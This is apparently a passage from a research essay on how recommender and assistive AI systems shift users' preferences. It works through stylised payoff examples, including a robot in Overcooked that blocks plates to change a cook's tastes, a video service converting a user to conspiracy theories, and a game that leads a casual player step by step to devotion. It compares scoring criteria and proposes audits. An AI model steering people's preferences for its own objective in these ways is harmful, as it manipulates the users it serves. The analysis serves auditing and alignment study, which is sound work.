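A claim that an objective creates an incentive for influence therefore has to specify whether it covers every equilibrium, at least one, or only the current one. Usage logs show only the current one. A small trial may not reveal the others either, because holding back is more profitable than pushing only when more than half of users rely on the feed. If everyone is guarded and a trial persuades a tenth of them to rely on it, pushing will still look better. To find the better equilibrium, a designer would have to estimate payoffs far from current behaviour, or make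 a binding public commitment across a whole region and see where both sides settle. A cautious designer who can do neither should judge the objective by its worst equilibrium.

### The user who stays away

In the exit example, a present-minded Bob closes his account because the video service can't commit to leaving him alone. His tastes don't change, so a test for preference influence detects none. But he gets 0, whereas he would have gotten 50 from a service he could trust.

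Whether the service has harmed Bob depends on what it is compared with. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes a prominent account in which a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. The paper measures expected harm by how much better off she would have been under a default decision. Bob has lost nothing if the default is not to launch the service, but he has lost 50 if the default is to launch it with a binding promise.

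The second default seems fairer if the company could easily have made such a promise. But the AI also loses 50 when Bob leaves, so a company that shares the AI's goal would want to make a binding promise if it could. In that case, the fault may lie less with the company than with the lack of anyone to check and enforce its promises.

An auditor who surveys only current users will miss people who would use the service if they trusted it. To estimate the value lost when these people stay away, the auditor could offer a random group of non-users a guarantee that an outside body enforces, then measure how many sign up and how much they value the service.

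### Who pays for self-protection

Suppose Bob can buy a filter that blocks conspiracy theories and costs him 20 over the five steps. With the filter, the service is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to him. Without it, the service is worth 50 − 500p, where p is the probability that the service will constantly expose him to conspiracy theories. So he buys the filter if p is above 4%.

If 5 services in 100 are harmful and nobody can tell which, a user like Bob buys a filter for every service he uses. Across the 100 services, such users spend 2,000 on filters, 1,900 of it for the 95 harmless ones.

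One view is that these costs are harm done by the AI, because nobody would buy filters if no service pushed conspiracy theories. On this view, the five harmful services are responsible for the whole 2,000, including what the other services' users pay. The opposing view is that people choose their own precautions and sometimes overestimate the danger. If no service were harmful and Bob bought a filter because of a false rumour, it would be odd to say an AI had harmed him.

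Users can also lose out by protecting themselves from an AI that has no bad aims. The jazz fans who skipped a hit they liked were steering a platform designed only to please them. If the trial had included a jazz track, they would not have had to skip the hit. This suggests that it is more useful to ask whether an easy design change would have spared users the loss than to ask who is to blame. If it would have, the loss should count against the design, whatever the AI's aims.

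To apply this, an auditor would have to measure the money and time that users spend on protection and the value of what they avoid. One way is to give some users a guarantee and see which precautions they drop. Direct controls might also reduce the money and time that precautions take. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* predicts that letting users state their preferences, and explaining recommendations to them, would increase transparency and trust. It also warns that people may give inaccurate answers about their preferences to steer the system.

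### Which self keeps the score

In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person's tastes shift toward whatever she does. A human and a robot make soup together in a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, and each soup needs three onions and one plate. The human gets θ points of enjoyment for each onion she delivers and 1 − θ for each plate. Each onion she delivers moves θ halfway to 1, and each plate halves it.

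Suppose she starts at θ = 0, so she likes only plates, and the robot does whichever job she leaves. If the robot blocks the plates, she carries onions instead, because she also wants the soup finished. The points for the soup are the same either way, so the scores below for the first soup leave them out.

| Scored by | She carries the plate | She carries the onions |
|---|---|---|
| Her taste at each moment | 1 | 0 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25 |
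| Her initial taste | 1 | 0 |
| The taste of someone who likes only onions | 0 | 3 |

A robot that maximises real-time reward therefore blocks the plates. One that maximises her initial reward leaves them alone, but it resists changes in taste that she would bring about herself. Suppose she wanders past the onions and could easily drop one in a pot on her way back. Carroll and colleagues point out that this robot would try to stop her, because she might come to like doing so.

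If doing nothing means taking whichever job she leaves, blocking the plates also fails the stricter criterion that every self must agree to a policy, because her initial self scores the blocking at 0 instead of 1. The criterion extends the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that a nudge is acceptable if the person approves of it both before and after. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein require only approval afterwards, and Bob's conversion would pass that test.

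Carroll and colleagues count only selves that could arise under some AI policy, and which selves could arise also depends on what the person does. Suppose the video service might add fact-checks, which natural Bob values at 2 and influenced Bob at −5. If Bob can't leave, influenced Bob might arise, so he can veto the fact-checks. If Bob would always leave before the first exposure, influenced Bob can't arise and has no veto. If Bob might still become influenced by reading conspiracy theories elsewhere, influenced Bob can veto the fact-checks again.

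Bernheim and Rangel's *Beyond revealed preference* proposes a similar criterion based on choices. Roughly, one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. This avoids overruling her choices, but an auditor has to describe the options by their consequences. A jazz fan always skips the hit because that brings her jazz, though she may like the hit very much.

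Each way of scoring needs different data.

| Criterion | What an auditor has to measure |
|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Satisfaction at each moment, on a scale that means the same before and after her tastes change |
| Initial reward | Her tastes before she first used the system, including her views on situations she had not yet met |
| Every self agrees | The views of every self that the AI and her own choices could produce, including those that never arise |

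The last of these looks impossible to collect from one person. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning from many people, assuming that somebody else is already in each cognitive state. That may work for a taste for onions, but it is less convincing for political views, because someone who formed a view through years of reading may hold it differently from someone who got it from a feed.

### Does being able to respond make influence acceptable?

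None of these scores distinguishes a cook who tries an onion out of curiosity from one who tries it because a partner hid the plates. Many people would say this is the difference that matters. Friends and teachers often change what we want, and we mostly accept it because we can argue, walk away or change them in return. On this view, much influence by AI is acceptable for the same reason.

Franklin and colleagues describe a related defence from nudge designers, who argue that nudges influence behaviour without removing options. Because behaviour also shapes preferences, Franklin and colleagues want designers to consider "preference-change preferences", a person's preferences about how her preferences form. Learning and deliberate work on one's own character would usually satisfy these preferences, while induced addiction would not.

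Nora Ammann judges a change in values by the process that produces it. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann's provisional test is how far the person directs the change, and whether she can slow, stop or redirect it. The curious cook passes and the blocked one doesn't. One objection is that influenced Bob can close his account whenever he likes but no longer wants to. The test therefore has to apply while his earlier self can still act on it.

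A person may also choose to change. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, model people who adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. Someone with worldview α who considers adopting α′ values each later period at

(1 − λ)U(α′, z) + λU(α, z),

where z is what she would do under α′ and λ is the weight she gives to her current worldview. A low λ means that she has a flexible mindset. For Bob, a step of conspiracy theories after his conversion is worth 110(1 − λ) − 90λ = 110 − 200λ, compared with 10 for a harmless step now. If λ is below one half, he would rather be converted. A defender of the service could say that it merely offers such a Bob something he wants.

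But people can consent to each step and still reach an outcome they would have refused. Suppose λ is one half and a woman plays a game on her phone. The table shows how much each outlook values each way of playing.

| Her outlook | Plays occasionally | Plays daily | Plays all evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 10 | 4 | −20 |
| Keen | 0 | 20 | 14 |
| Devoted | 0 | 10 | 30 |

As a casual player, she values becoming devoted at (30 − 20)/2 = 5, which is less than the 10 she has now. But she values becoming keen at (20 + 4)/2 = 12, so she becomes keen. She then values becoming devoted at (30 + 14)/2 = 22, which is more than the 20 she gets from staying keen, so she changes again. Bernheim and colleagues call a person naive if she wrongly expects to keep each new worldview for good. If this player had foreseen the second change, she would have stayed casual, because she would have preferred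 a steady 10 to one period worth 12 followed by periods worth 5.

This case best supports the opposing view that unequal speed, memory and depth of reasoning make consent hollow. The company has watched thousands of players go from casual to devoted, while the player goes through it once. The company can offer daily play first because it knows what usually follows. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* expects users to consider the system's eventual equilibrium only rarely, so few would foresee the second step.

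Defenders of two-way influence can reply that doctors and teachers also know far more than the people they influence, yet we give them duties instead of forbidding their influence. They can add that an AI's advantages don't always work against the user. In the experiments by Chasnov and colleagues, people could lead when the machine responded instantly. Cen and colleagues show that a platform can earn less by using a richer set of user models if its users respond strategically.

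These replies show that inequality alone doesn't invalidate consent. But they don't address the phone player's problem, which is that the company can predict her future tastes and she can't. Her ability to respond should count in the company's favour only if she knows roughly how her tastes will change and can respond before they do.

To test for this, an auditor could have users and the company each predict the users' tastes six months ahead, then compare their errors. The company could also show some prospective users its forecast for people like them, to see how many still sign up. Later, it could offer a pause of several weeks and record who takes it and whether their old tastes return. If hardly anyone takes the pause, users may be content or may have lost the wish to stop. The sign-up rate among people who saw the forecast would help to tell which.
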